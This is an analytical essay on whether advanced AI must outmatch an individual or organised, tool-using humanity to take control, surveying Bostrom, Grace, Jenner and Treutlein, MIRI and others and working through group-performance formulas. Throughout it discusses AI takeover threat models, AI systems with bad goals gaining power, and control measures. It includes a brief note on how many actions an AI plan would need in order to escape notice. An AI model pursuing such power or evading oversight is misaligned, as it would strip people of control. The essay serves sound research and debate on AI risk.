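# Comparing advanced AI with organised, tool-using humanity instead of with a single person

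## The objection, and the argument it answers

Some of the best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity compare the AI with a single person. The AI will be smarter than any person, the argument goes, so people will be unable to stop it from taking control. Critics reply that the AI would face people organised in firms, states, markets and science, not a lone person. These people have inherited the knowledge of earlier generations and own a great deal of equipment, including ordinary software. Collective humanity in this sense is far more capable than any of its members, so an AI would also have to be far more capable than any one person to win. The bar is the level of capability that an AI side needs to outmatch a given human side. The dispute is about how high the bar is, and whether superhuman individual cognition (the thinking ability of one mind,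 apart from any group or outside tool) can clear it.

### From gorillas to machines

People have measured machines against one person since at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good inferred that such a machine could design still better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage in which he makes this argument.

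The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, built a well-known version of the argument on a comparison with animals. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and humanity owes its dominant position to them. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend in the same way on the machines. Stripped down, the inference runs:

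1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI could become more intelligent than humans.
3. AI could therefore come to dominate humans.

The problem is that "humans" can mean different things in the two lines. In the first line it means a species of billions with a long history, since no single human dominates the gorillas. In the second line it is natural to read it as "a human", because people usually measure intelligence person by person. A machine that outthinks one person satisfies that reading, but the conclusion follows only if the species' power comes from individual cognition. The size of the lead also matters. In OUP Canada's description of Bostrom's book, machine brains surpass human brains as human brains surpass those of other animals, which is a much larger lead than being somewhat cleverer than the cleverest scientist.

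Bostrom's argument takes society into account. The preface to *Superintelligence* credits humans' modest advantage in general intelligence with producing language, technology and complex social organisation, and adds that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. An earlier essay of the same name (2009) describes human brain power as arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. On this view, technology and institutions come from the brain, so a better brain would in time improve them too. François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher whose 2017 essay argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, disagrees. In the summary reproduced in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck".

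Much of the disagreement is about whether the bottleneck is individual intelligence or the accumulated stock of knowledge, equipment and working relationships. If it is intelligence, raising it improves everything else. If it is the accumulated stock, a more intelligent newcomer gains little until it has access to that stock, and adds only a little to it alone.

### Agents, tools and three forms of superintelligence

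Agentic AI pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. A non-agentic tool does a task on request and leaves the goal and the overall plan to its user. Suppose a retailer wants higher profits. With tools, a manager decides that the firm needs a demand forecast, asks one program for it, reads the result, and then asks another program for advertising copy. An agentic system is told to raise profits and works out that forecasts and advertisements would help. Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the cognitive labour may be almost the same in both cases. The difference is that the agent also automates the high-level strategy.

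Agency comes in degrees. Grace's scale starts with a thermostat, moves to one that controls the windows intelligently, and ends near a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) instead draws the line by whether a system gives the impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and argues that much so-called agentic AI is a facade. That may be right about the inner nature of these systems, but in a contest for power it matters more whether a person still has to choose the steps.

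Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for three kinds of system. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. To a digital mind sped up a million-fold, crossing the globe at the speed of light would feel about as long as a jet flight feels to a person, so fast minds that need to talk a lot would benefit from being in the same building. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If a Newton or an Einstein arises once for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking exceeds ours by at least as much as ours exceeds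 that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

These systems would suit different work. Speed helps most with long sequences in which each step depends on the one before. Having many workers helps with tasks they can divide and do at the same time, such as Bostrom's examples of building a space shuttle and running a hamburger franchise. Quality matters for problems whose parts depend on one another so heavily that nobody can solve and check them separately. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of literary hacks could have produced Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, and suspects that some intellectual problems are beyond any number of ordinary humans. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything at least as well as a comparable collective, since it has less communication overhead, though groups often bring a wider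 variety of knowledge and approaches than a single worker has.

Bostrom counts firms, countries and humankind as a whole as loosely organised intelligent systems, and a collective superintelligence must by definition outperform them all. A 50% rise in world population would fall far short of producing one. His definitions of speed and quality superintelligence mention only the human mind, so they carry no such guarantee. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes the tougher comparison in its general definition, describing artificial superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. The objection has little force against a system defined that way, but it does apply to earlier systems that exceed the best individual humans by some margin, and to any argument that moves from those to the stronger kind without justification.

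### Alice, Bob and the moving target

Grace's essay, written for the research project AI Impacts, lists gaps in the case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. The case holds that advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be very bad for people, and that systems with such goals could take control of the future from people, either by destroying humanity quickly or by accumulating power and resources over time. The last claim depends partly on how strong AI systems are relative to people, and Grace raises two separate points about it.

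One objection is that humans are powerful largely because they share and accumulate small discoveries, not because of individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas, along with furniture, electronics and information. Most of Bob's advantages came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob's contemporaries also coordinate far better than Alice's. At best, Alice might have an occasional meeting of several tribes, with some trade, whereas Bob has banks, instant messaging and the internet.

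The example is well designed because it gives the better brain to the poorer person. But it doesn't show what a far better brain would do if it had Bob's society to draw on. Grace answers that even today geniuses live basically like people of average intelligence. That is fair about their comforts but less obviously true of their influence on events.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, describes real counterparts to Alice. In 1846 two British ships became trapped in sea ice at King William Island in the Arctic, which the local Netsilik Inuit regard as rich in resources. The crews were well prepared and their leader, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic expedition, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island about fifty years later and survived because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills they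 had inherited. Levy also cites an experiment in which a demonstrator raked in sweets with the tines pointing down, so that many slipped through. Chimpanzees flipped the rake over and did better, while children tended to copy the demonstrator. Levy concludes that for humans, learning the local way of doing things generally works better than working it out from scratch.

Bostrom, however, gives evidence that organisation achieves little without the right kind of brain. Many distinctly human abilities are highly developed in small, isolated hunter-gatherer bands. Ants never develop them despite living in large, orderly societies, and neither do chimpanzees given intensive human training. The two arguments are compatible. Human power seems to have needed a certain kind of brain before knowledge and tools could start to accumulate, and once they had, differences in what people had accumulated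 came to explain far more than differences between brains. An AI somewhat smarter than a person would arrive during that later stage.

If someone twice as smart as any other human joined a modern economy, they would get a larger share of the technology on sale, but that technology would not be twice as good. Grace thinks people who expect a single, slightly superhuman system to overtake everyone through its own inventions are mistaking a society's output for one person's, as if one such mind could replace the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

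Grace also argues that "human level" keeps rising because people keep getting better tools, including AI. An agentic AI should therefore be compared with a person who has the best tools available at the time. An agentic system that made art would be much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person in late 2022, who could use image generators. If people keep getting new AI capabilities as tools, agentic AI need never have an overwhelming lead at important tasks, though Grace allows that it might and names some advantages that agents would keep. The argument depends on people getting these tools, which won't happen where developers cannot build a tool version of a capability or choose not to release one.

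### What the objection leaves standing

Grace does not claim that this proves AI is safe. AI systems can plausibly get most of humanity's recorded knowledge by reading it, and Grace's best guess is that they would easily beat people at extracting what is useful from it and at coordinating with one another. They would then be even better placed to compete than the story about individual intelligence implies, so the mistake about where human power comes from might make little difference to the outcome. Grace also accepts that AI systems that together exceed a large number of people could make great progress. Holden Karnofsky's reply to the objection starts from that possibility, with an AI population of many copies.

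Society's head start also does not protect every field, because in some fields achievement depends on the few most capable people. Grace imagines a scale of mathematical difficulty on which several people can solve problems at level nine and nobody can solve one at level ten. Human society as a whole cannot solve a level-ten problem either, so the first AI to solve one would surpass all of society while being only mildly better than the best human.

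After these concessions, the remaining objection is mostly about access. An AI that has only read the internet may lack knowledge that people pass on through habit and direct teaching, or that is built into the design of a factory whose owner could not write it down. Much of a person's power also depends on affordances, meaning the access, rights, money and positions that society allows someone to use, and people may allow AI systems rather few. If an AI's owners keep the proceeds of its work, it does not grow rich by working. For such reasons, Grace expects AI of around human level neither to destroy the world immediately nor to amass power as easily as one might imagine. In the long run, more powerful systems might still take control if nothing else changed.

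The argument about tools has a similarly limited aim, and Grace says outright that it does not show humans to be better than AI systems. A smaller gap in capability would make any loss of human control slower and easier to prevent. The argument therefore weakens the rapid destruction scenario more than the gradual accumulation scenario, which remains possible in a weaker form that depends on what people permit. Grace concludes overall that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that there is no clear way to conclude it is overwhelmingly likely.

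Grace accepts that "Intellect surely helps", and Bob's comforts are the product of a great deal of it. Elsewhere in the essay, Grace makes a different and more sceptical argument, that greater intelligence may not outweigh money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a modest premium. The argument from shared knowledge does not depend on this one, because a society could owe its technology to centuries of accumulation even if cleverness beat wealth in every rivalry within it. The earnings figure is also weak evidence about AI, since it compares humans with other humans in the same economy. Grace replies that the human range is wide, at least in chess, where the gap between the best and worst players looks comparable to the gap between an amateur and someone moving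 at random.

### Earlier versions

The objection is at least nine years older than Grace's essay. In *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence*, Tony Prescott (2013) called setting advanced AI against average human intelligence an "inappropriate comparison", and proposed measuring it against the collective intelligence of the world's population together with its technology. The same year, The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, published a popular version of the argument, which objects to stripping humans of their "intelligence-enhancing artifacts", from red ochre and papyrus to the telephone and AI itself.

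Prescott claimed more than Grace later would. He argued that any advance in AI is also an advance for the culture that produced it, so the enhanced human collective must improve in step, and AI as a separate entity is unlikely ever to surpass it. This argument works for AI that stays under human control. An AI with aims of its own would not count as part of the human collective, and its improvements would not automatically be humanity's. Prescott considered such a split but dismissed it as anthropomorphism, because AI need not share the human instinct for tribalism. The case Grace outlines doesn't depend on that instinct, because it relies on the idea that most goals give a system some reason to acquire resources and control.

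AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) treats human groups as intelligences that already outperform individuals. A hospital, for example, can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person working in it. The page proposes studying how people have tried to control such institutions, in case this helps with AI, but warns that the comparison is limited because a fence that holds people will not reliably hold software. One commenter there suggested measuring an AI against increasingly large opponents, beginning with a big scientific institute, then a national state, then all human science of the past hundred years.

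In a 2017 essay, Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion equate intelligence with the problem-solving of individual agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the word "individual" adds nothing here. On its view, it matters little whether there are a hundred agents or one, so long as the whole behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way when seen from outside. This seems right about the AI side of the comparison, but it does not justify reducing the human side to one person.

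Another passage in the reply does address the human side of the comparison. Go players had developed their knowledge through a vast body of recorded games, yet the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best of them after three days of playing against itself, starting from scratch. Long-accumulated knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee a lead in a field where a machine can generate its own experience that quickly. Go is unusually well suited to this because a computer can play out a whole game with almost no computation, while nobody can run through a clinical trial or a war in the same way. MIRI, however, sees no sharp line between Go and the more general problems that people solve.

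*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) named the two things the sides had been arguing over: "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. More recently, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) extends the social view of intelligence to machines. It describes a "society of thought" inside every reasoning model, and populations of AI agents that are beginning to copy themselves and collaborate at scale. If that description is even roughly right, AI will also have the advantage of collective intelligence, and a fair comparison needs to be between groups of humans and groups of AIs.

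## Deciding who is compared with whom

Anyone judging whether AI could outmatch humanity has to say which AI and which humans they mean, and at what date, since both change. Writers often leave this out, and some of them disagree because they have different comparisons in mind. A chess engine can beat every person alive at chess and still pose no danger to a government, whereas a million AI workers of ordinary ability might seriously rival a state even if none of them could ever beat a grandmaster.

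### The candidates on each side

In a note to the essay, Grace defines "superhuman" systems as only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Grace's doubts about a rapid takeover mostly concern a small number of these systems.

*The Problem*, MIRI's overview of the danger from AI, expects strong AI systems to fall well outside the human range. One reason it gives is that the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, because it could widen only so much before it hindered walking upright, whereas an AI developer can sometimes get ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will stop for long at the level of the best human scientists. But to compare AI with all of society, we need to know how large its lead over those scientists would be, and the argument doesn't establish how much more capable ten times the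 chips would make a system.

In the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), Karnofsky argues that a population of AI systems would be grounds for extreme concern even if they were no smarter than people. The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also look beyond a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They focus instead on economic forces, many decentralised agents, and a society that changes along with its AI.

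Comparing populations also requires deciding how much of the AI population to count. Grace points out that AI systems slightly more capable in total than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. Between those extremes, the outcome depends on how much thinking the systems do in total and how much of it goes towards a takeover. Some AI labour is not goal-directed, some is not very intelligent, and most of the rest may go to tasks that people assigned. Only the remainder counts towards the AI side in a contest for power.

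The human side of the comparison can be one person, a firm, a state, the whole of science, or tool-assisted humans, meaning people with the best non-agentic tools of their day. The reader who proposed a series of opponents on the AI Impacts page matched some of them to feats. The reader suggested that to improve itself, an AI should probably be at least on the level of a large scientific institute, and that to influence human life, it should outpace all the science of the past hundred years, perhaps by 10 to 100 times. These are guesses without calculations, and the second looks too strict, since much weaker systems can influence people's lives. But choosing the opponent by the feat is sensible. To steal from a bank, an AI has to get past the bank, its software suppliers and the police, while to gain lasting control of the world, it has to deal with nearly everyone, though perhaps not all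 at once.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) consider a series of increasingly strong AI systems, rather than a single level of AI, and ask whether one of them will eventually be strong enough.

| AI side | Human side | Who argues from it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system far above any person | One person | I. J. Good, in defining the ultraintelligent machine | Machines could take over the work of designing machines. How one would fare against a society stays open. |
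| One system slightly above the best human | Society as a whole | Grace | One such system will not out-invent society where the work needs many hands. Many systems, or much stronger ones, might. |
| Agentic AI | Tool-assisted humans of the same date | Grace | How much of the AI's lead comes from agency itself, if people really have the tools. |
| Systems far above the human range | Humanity | *The Problem*; Bostrom | Some level of capability might be enough. When it would arrive, and what defences people would have by then, are separate questions. |
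| An AI population, each member no smarter than a person | Humanity | *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* | Numbers might be enough without superior individual cognition. The result depends heavily on the count. |
| A succession of ever stronger systems | Humanity | Jenner and Treutlein | AI could eventually pass a bar that stayed where it is. |
| Many separate AI agents | An economy that changes along with them | Epoch AI | How power could shift through trade and competition. A sudden seizure by one system needs another analysis. |
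| Any system | An institute, then a state, then a century of science | A reader of the AI Impacts page | Which opponents the system has passed at a given task. |

Several rows can be true at once. Society may far outclass a single slightly superhuman system in the year it appears, but may still lose to a later system or to a large population of systems.

### The Manhattan Project estimate

Grace's best-known number, about a hundred thousand, belongs to the second row of the table. The Manhattan Project took roughly that many people several years. Grace argues that if groups of that size sometimes produce remarkable new weapons, nobody should expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to produce even better ones, and that this expectation is wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

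Suppose a project employs *N* people for *T* years, for a total of *N* × *T* person-years of work. A single mind that does *q* times as much work per year as the average employee would need *N* × *T* / *q* years to do it all. To finish in the same *T* years, it would need *q* = *N*, however long the project lasted. If 100,000 people work for three years, the total is 300,000 person-years. A mind twice as productive as the average employee would need 150,000 years, and one ten times as productive would need 30,000. The expectation therefore fails even if "somewhat smarter" is interpreted very loosely.

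Grace calls von Neumann "mythically smart", but his joining the Manhattan Project did not bring it to a quick end. Grace allows that a few particular people may have kept the project from taking twice as many person-years, and thinks they were more likely running things than doing science directly. This is a large concession, because if five people saved as much labour as the whole project used, each was worth about 20,000 average workers. They could be worth that much only because they had a workforce to direct. A clever newcomer might do the same, but only if other people first gave them the authority to direct one.

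So the estimate assumes that output grows in proportion to the number of workers. Sometimes it does. AI Impacts gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. AI Impacts also mentions obstacles to this, including Parkinson's Law, the observation that work expands to fill the time available for it. If meetings, mistakes and duplicated effort meant that the project's hundred thousand people got through only as much as ten thousand perfectly organised ones, a single mind would have to match only those ten thousand, a tenth of the original number. Specialisation makes the single mind's task harder, because people with different skills can together make things that none of them could make alone in any amount of time. A mind that lacked one essential skill would never finish, however fast it was at the rest.

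Adding up labour makes sense for a parallel task, which many workers can split up and do at once. It doesn't make sense for a best-member task, where a group does about as well as its strongest member. Grace's level-ten mathematics problem is a best-member task, because adding people who can only reach level nine doesn't help.

The estimate also assumes that one mind counts as one worker. A reader of Grace's essay objected that an AI only as smart as a human, but running much faster, might be closer to one civilisation than to one person. At 100,000 times human speed, a single mind could do 300,000 person-years of thinking in three years. But most of the Manhattan Project's staff built and ran industrial plants, and faster thinking does not make concrete set sooner. Far fewer than a hundred thousand people designed the bomb, though, so an AI that only had to match the designers would be compared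 with a much smaller group. The assumption also fails when many copies of one system are running, since each copy is another worker.

The estimate holds up well within its own row. Grace does not apply it beyond that row, and says that a more intelligent entity will probably not accomplish what a society can unless it is itself on the scale of a society.

### Stronger systems and a moving threshold

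Jenner and Treutlein object that "somewhat superhuman" is the wrong measure because the size of the risk depends so much on how much "somewhat" means. They argue instead that developers will by default keep building more capable systems until some of them can disempower humanity.

Their reason is that people want difficult things. Some aims are hard in themselves, such as preventing all diseases. Others get harder because of competition. Suppose a political party has an AI that isn't dangerous but places advertisements well enough to win an election. Once the other party has a powerful AI too, winning takes a better system. Jenner and Treutlein think people will eventually set aims that are harder to achieve than disempowering humanity, and that a system able to achieve them will be dangerous if its goals are bad.

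Grace argued that the same economic incentives could hold developers back, since a system that does damage is a poor product. Jenner and Treutlein agree that most people won't build something they know will end badly, but they worry about cases in which people don't know. The world might get worse so gradually that nobody notices, or a safety method might work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, when it is too late to correct.

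There also has to be room to improve on human performance. Grace notes that some tasks have very little. A machine can't beat the best humans at tic-tac-toe, forks are already about as good as they can be, and AI probably can't forecast weather much further ahead than people do. Jenner and Treutlein answer that their argument requires plenty of room only in some valuable tasks and in taking over the world. They expect AI to be better at taking over than people are at preventing it. They assume most of their readers will accept this and don't argue for it, although it is close to the whole point in dispute.

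The reply answers the Manhattan Project estimate, because a factor of a hundred thousand is no permanent protection if AI capability can grow by that much. But AI capability is sure to overtake humanity's only if humanity's stays flat or grows more slowly, and a reader pressed this point in the comments. The reader agreed that some AI system could take over the world of 2022. By the time anyone builds it, though, the reader argued that people will have had more experience of aligning and controlling AI, and may have AI systems helping them to keep others in check. The reader asked why we should then expect a takeover rather than AI systems that work for people out of self-interest, in a market economy where people own most of the property.

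As an analogy, the reader pointed out that for much of history a small group of civilians acting together could defeat even a trained soldier with a sword and shield. Guns, cannons and missiles have since made each soldier far more powerful. By Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning, a single soldier should eventually be able to take over the world, but no single soldier can take even a small city. The reader added that the idea isn't entirely fanciful, because the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably repeat it. Military coups come closest today, but the plotters have to win over a significant part of the army, and many coups fail because people who plan to break their promises have trouble trusting one another.

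One of the two authors replied that their response did not address this well, and gave other reasons for worry. AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it too quickly for people and institutions to adapt, in which case it seems very unlikely that AI systems would settle into human society as hoped. Even with slower progress, the author expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. People might also lose control without any single system seizing it, if they owned the whole economy on paper but found it harder and harder to get what they wanted from it. The reader doubted that the rapid change would take less than six months, but feared that even several years of clear warning might not be enough for society to adapt.

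The soldier analogy shows that a fighter's growing power does not by itself bring world domination closer, because the fighter's opponents get better weapons too. It is less useful for predicting what AI systems would do. Most soldiers want to serve their country, as the reader observed, but people disagree about whether AI systems will want anything similar. The Inca case also shows what can happen when only one side has the new weapons. People would be in the position of a modern army rather than the Inca only if they had AI systems that reliably took their side. The author reached a similar conclusion, and thought the answer depended on how well people could use AI to supervise other AI.

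A second exchange in those comments concerns the word "eventually". Another reader noted that the world doesn't need to become perfectly safe, as long as the risk shrinks fast enough. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% this decade and halved in every decade after it, the total over all future time would stay below 2%. An author accepted this as a weakness of the post. Besides showing that developers will always build something stronger, the argument has to show that people's defences will fall behind at some point, and how likely that is.

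The same disagreement came up over MIRI's overview, *The Problem*. A critic argued that the world that faces superintelligence will differ from today's because it will already have AI systems of roughly human level. An author replied that they agreed on most major points, including that control research, which looks for ways to keep AI systems in check even when they have bad goals, would have a better chance if progress were slow. The author was more pessimistic about whether that would be enough, since the work might be too fast and sloppy to save anyone. By then neither side was defending a fixed threshold, and they differed mainly over how much time and useful AI help people would get.

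### Errors to look for

Each of these mistakes can favour either side.

1. Holding the human side fixed while AI advances. This is the fault that the reader found in Jenner and Treutlein's reply, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brings the same charge against the scenario *AI 2027*. To spot it, write a date next to each side. If the AI comes from ten years ahead and the police, laws and security software come from today, the comparison is unfair to people. The reverse also happens, when someone credits people with years of better defences and leaves the attacker as it was.

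2. Counting the same AI systems on both sides. An author may add up all the AI labour in the world to show how strong the AI side is, and then reassure readers that people will have AI guards. The guards are part of the total. Prescott made a related mistake in crediting every advance in AI to the human collective. The remedy is to ask whose aims each system would serve in the contest and to enter it once. If nobody knows, the estimate should be run both ways. People need the same care. Jenner and Treutlein mean their argument to cover an AI that only gives advice, together with the people who carry out its plans, and those people can't also count as part of the resistance.

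3. Assuming ideal coordination for one side only. The signs are often grammatical: "humanity" notices the danger and responds, as if it were one person, or "the AI" acts as a single agent when the scenario contains thousands of systems built by rival firms. Jenner and Treutlein give costly failures of coordination as one reason why corporations don't overpower humanity, and the states and firms that would have to resist an AI suffer from such failures too. A fair comparison asks of both sides who has to cooperate, how they would communicate, and what any of them would gain by defecting.

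## Measuring how far a group outperforms its members

How far a group outperforms one person depends on the kind of work, so no single multiplier can convert individual ability into group ability. Adding up labour, as in the Manhattan Project estimate, works for pouring concrete but not for choosing a chess move. A comparison between an AI and a firm or state therefore needs to specify the kind of work involved.

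Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from a website about AI alignment, illustrates this with two companies. The best airliner that Boeing can design is probably far better than the best that any one Boeing engineer could design alone. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have chosen its strongest player, but it would probably not have played far above that person's level, so it would have lost to the world champion.

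### Steiner's types of task

The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave researchers a way to sort tasks by what a group can add. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, held that a group's achievement depends on the task, on its members' resources and motivation, and on how they coordinate. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe the fuller classification that he published in 1972. It separates tasks that people can divide from tasks that each member has to do whole, and tasks where quantity counts from tasks where quality counts. It also sorts tasks by how the members' contributions combine, which matters most here:

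- In an additive task, such as pulling a weight, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. Twice as many equally strong people have twice the potential.
- In a disjunctive task, such as solving a puzzle, the group has to settle on one answer. Its potential is that of its best member, so this is the best-member task of the earlier sections.
- In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed. Climbers on one rope move at the pace of the slowest, and a larger party is more likely to include someone very slow.
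- In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' judgements, and errors in opposite directions cancel. According to the University of Oregon's *Task performance*, an outline of the typology, the average should beat most of the members.
- In a discretionary task, the group decides for itself how to combine the contributions.

Real projects mix these types. Designing an airliner takes a huge amount of calculation and drawing, which is additive, but the design is also conjunctive because one failed part can bring the aircraft down. Boeing can cope because the work is divisible. It can give the wing to wing specialists and have others check it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe climbers similarly sending their best members ahead to fix ropes for the rest.

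Computer security is also conjunctive, and it is harder to divide because every employee has an inbox. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and each is 99% likely to ignore a fraudulent email. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them ignore it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A large organisation can therefore be easier to break into than a small one. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI plan that needed a thousand separate actions to escape notice.

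How well a group could do is only a baseline. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give a formula from the psychologists Hackman and Morris for what it does in practice:

actual performance = potential performance − process losses + process gains

*Group Size* (Jorgensen, 1973) tested Steiner's own version, which includes only the losses, on multiple-choice questions. These losses can be large even in simple work. Ingham et al. (1974), drawing on a later summary, report that in Max Ringelmann's early rope-pulling experiments, the members of eight-person groups pulled at 49% of their average individual ability, so eight people did the work of about four. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck attribute most of this loss to timing, since people in a group don't all pull at the same moment, but people also slacken when nobody can tell who is pulling.

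Experimenters test whether talking helps people brainstorm by comparing a real group with a "nominal" one, whose members write down ideas alone. They pool the nominal group's lists and remove duplicates. Real groups hardly ever produce as many ideas as nominal ones, and their ideas are no better on average. Real groups produce fewer ideas mainly because only one person can speak at a time.

On a best-member task, groups usually fall short because they don't recognise their best answer. In 1954 the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave a problem to three-person US Air Force crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to choose the right answer in a tenth of cases when the pilot, who had the highest status, had found it beforehand, and in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it. Some problems avoid this difficulty because everyone can recognise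 a correct solution once somebody has stated it, which is often true of mathematical proofs but rarely of diplomatic strategies.

### Three formulas

**The best of many people.** Suppose that ability at some task follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write Φ(x) for the share of people who score less than x standard deviations above the mean, and φ(x) for the height of the bell curve there. The chance that all *n* members of a random group score below that point is Φ(x) multiplied by itself *n* times. From this it follows that

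expected best = μ + σ ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where the integral runs over all values of x. It comes to about 3.2 for a thousand people and 4.9 for a million. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the expected best is about 149 in the first group and 173 in the second, so a thousand times as many people add 24 points. The whole world population of about eight billion reaches roughly 6.4 standard deviations. Tests cannot measure people that far out, and real abilities need not follow the normal curve there, but the slow growth is the important part.

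Adding more people helps very little once a machine has passed the best human. A machine five standard deviations above the human mean would beat the expected best of a million people but lose to the expected best of eight billion. A machine at seven standard deviations would beat the expected best of several hundred billion people, more than have ever lived.

If people either solve a problem or don't, and each has an independent chance *p* of solving it, the chance that at least one of *n* people solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* at 50%, two people have a 75% chance and three have 87.5%, while a twenty-first person raises the chance by less than one in a million. If *p* is zero for everyone, as with Grace's level-ten mathematics problem, the group's chance is zero no matter how many people it has.

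**The average of many estimates.** Suppose that each person's estimate is typically wrong by σ, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, perhaps because they read the same newspapers. The variance of the average is the average of all the variances and covariances, which is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). The typical error is the square root of that:

error of the average = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging the estimates of a hundred people cuts the error to a tenth of one person's. With a correlation of just 0.1, ten people cut it to 44% and a hundred cut it to 33%. At that correlation, no crowd gets below about 32%, the square root of 0.1, so a million people are about as accurate as ten people with independent errors. A machine whose typical error was a quarter of a person's would be more accurate than the whole crowd. A million copies of that machine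 would probably also gain little from averaging, since copies tend to share their mistakes.

**Work that people cannot split.** If a fraction *s* of a job has to be done in sequence, and *n* equally fast workers share the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of parallel computers, gives the limit on how much faster a group can finish a job than one person when part of the work can't be divided. Suppose a job would take one person 20 months, and one of those months is a series of steps that each depend on the one before. Nineteen people can finish the other 19 months' work in one month, so the job takes two months and the speed-up is 10. Even a million people would still need one month for the sequential steps, so when 5% of the work can't be divided, the speed-up can never exceed 20.

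A faster mind avoids this limit only if the indivisible part consists of thinking. A mind ten times as fast as a person's would then finish the month's work in three days. Arbital concludes that corporations have no basic speed advantage over their own employees. AISafety.info, a website that answers introductory questions about AI risk, gives the example that no number of people working together could write an operating system in one minute.

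| People | Additive work, as a multiple of one person's | Expected best member, in standard deviations above the mean | Error of the average when ρ = 0.1 | Speed-up when 5% cannot be split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 44% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 33% | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 32% | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 32% | 20.0 |

These figures leave out process losses, so they overstate how well large groups perform. Even so, going from a thousand people to a million barely changes the values in the last two columns.

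### Small groups in the laboratory

Most of the older experiments, several of which AI Impacts summarises, compared groups with individuals working alone. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw timed individuals and four-person groups on spatial and logical puzzles, and on verbal tasks that involved arranging words to end a text. On the problems that anyone could solve, the groups did much better, mostly because they succeeded more often. Nobody solved the last two problems. On those, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. This checking by other members is a benefit of working together that a person alone would find hard to copy.

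A group's higher success rate doesn't by itself show that its members helped one another. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four people working in separate rooms will solve it.

In 1952 Donald Taylor and William Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play a version of twenty questions. The groups did better than the individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs. The game may leave little for a third and fourth player to do, since the players need each answer before they can choose the next question. In Robert Thorndike's 1938 experiments, groups were better than individuals at completing vocabulary items and limericks and at solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords, which requires fitting all the words together instead of finding one answer at a time.

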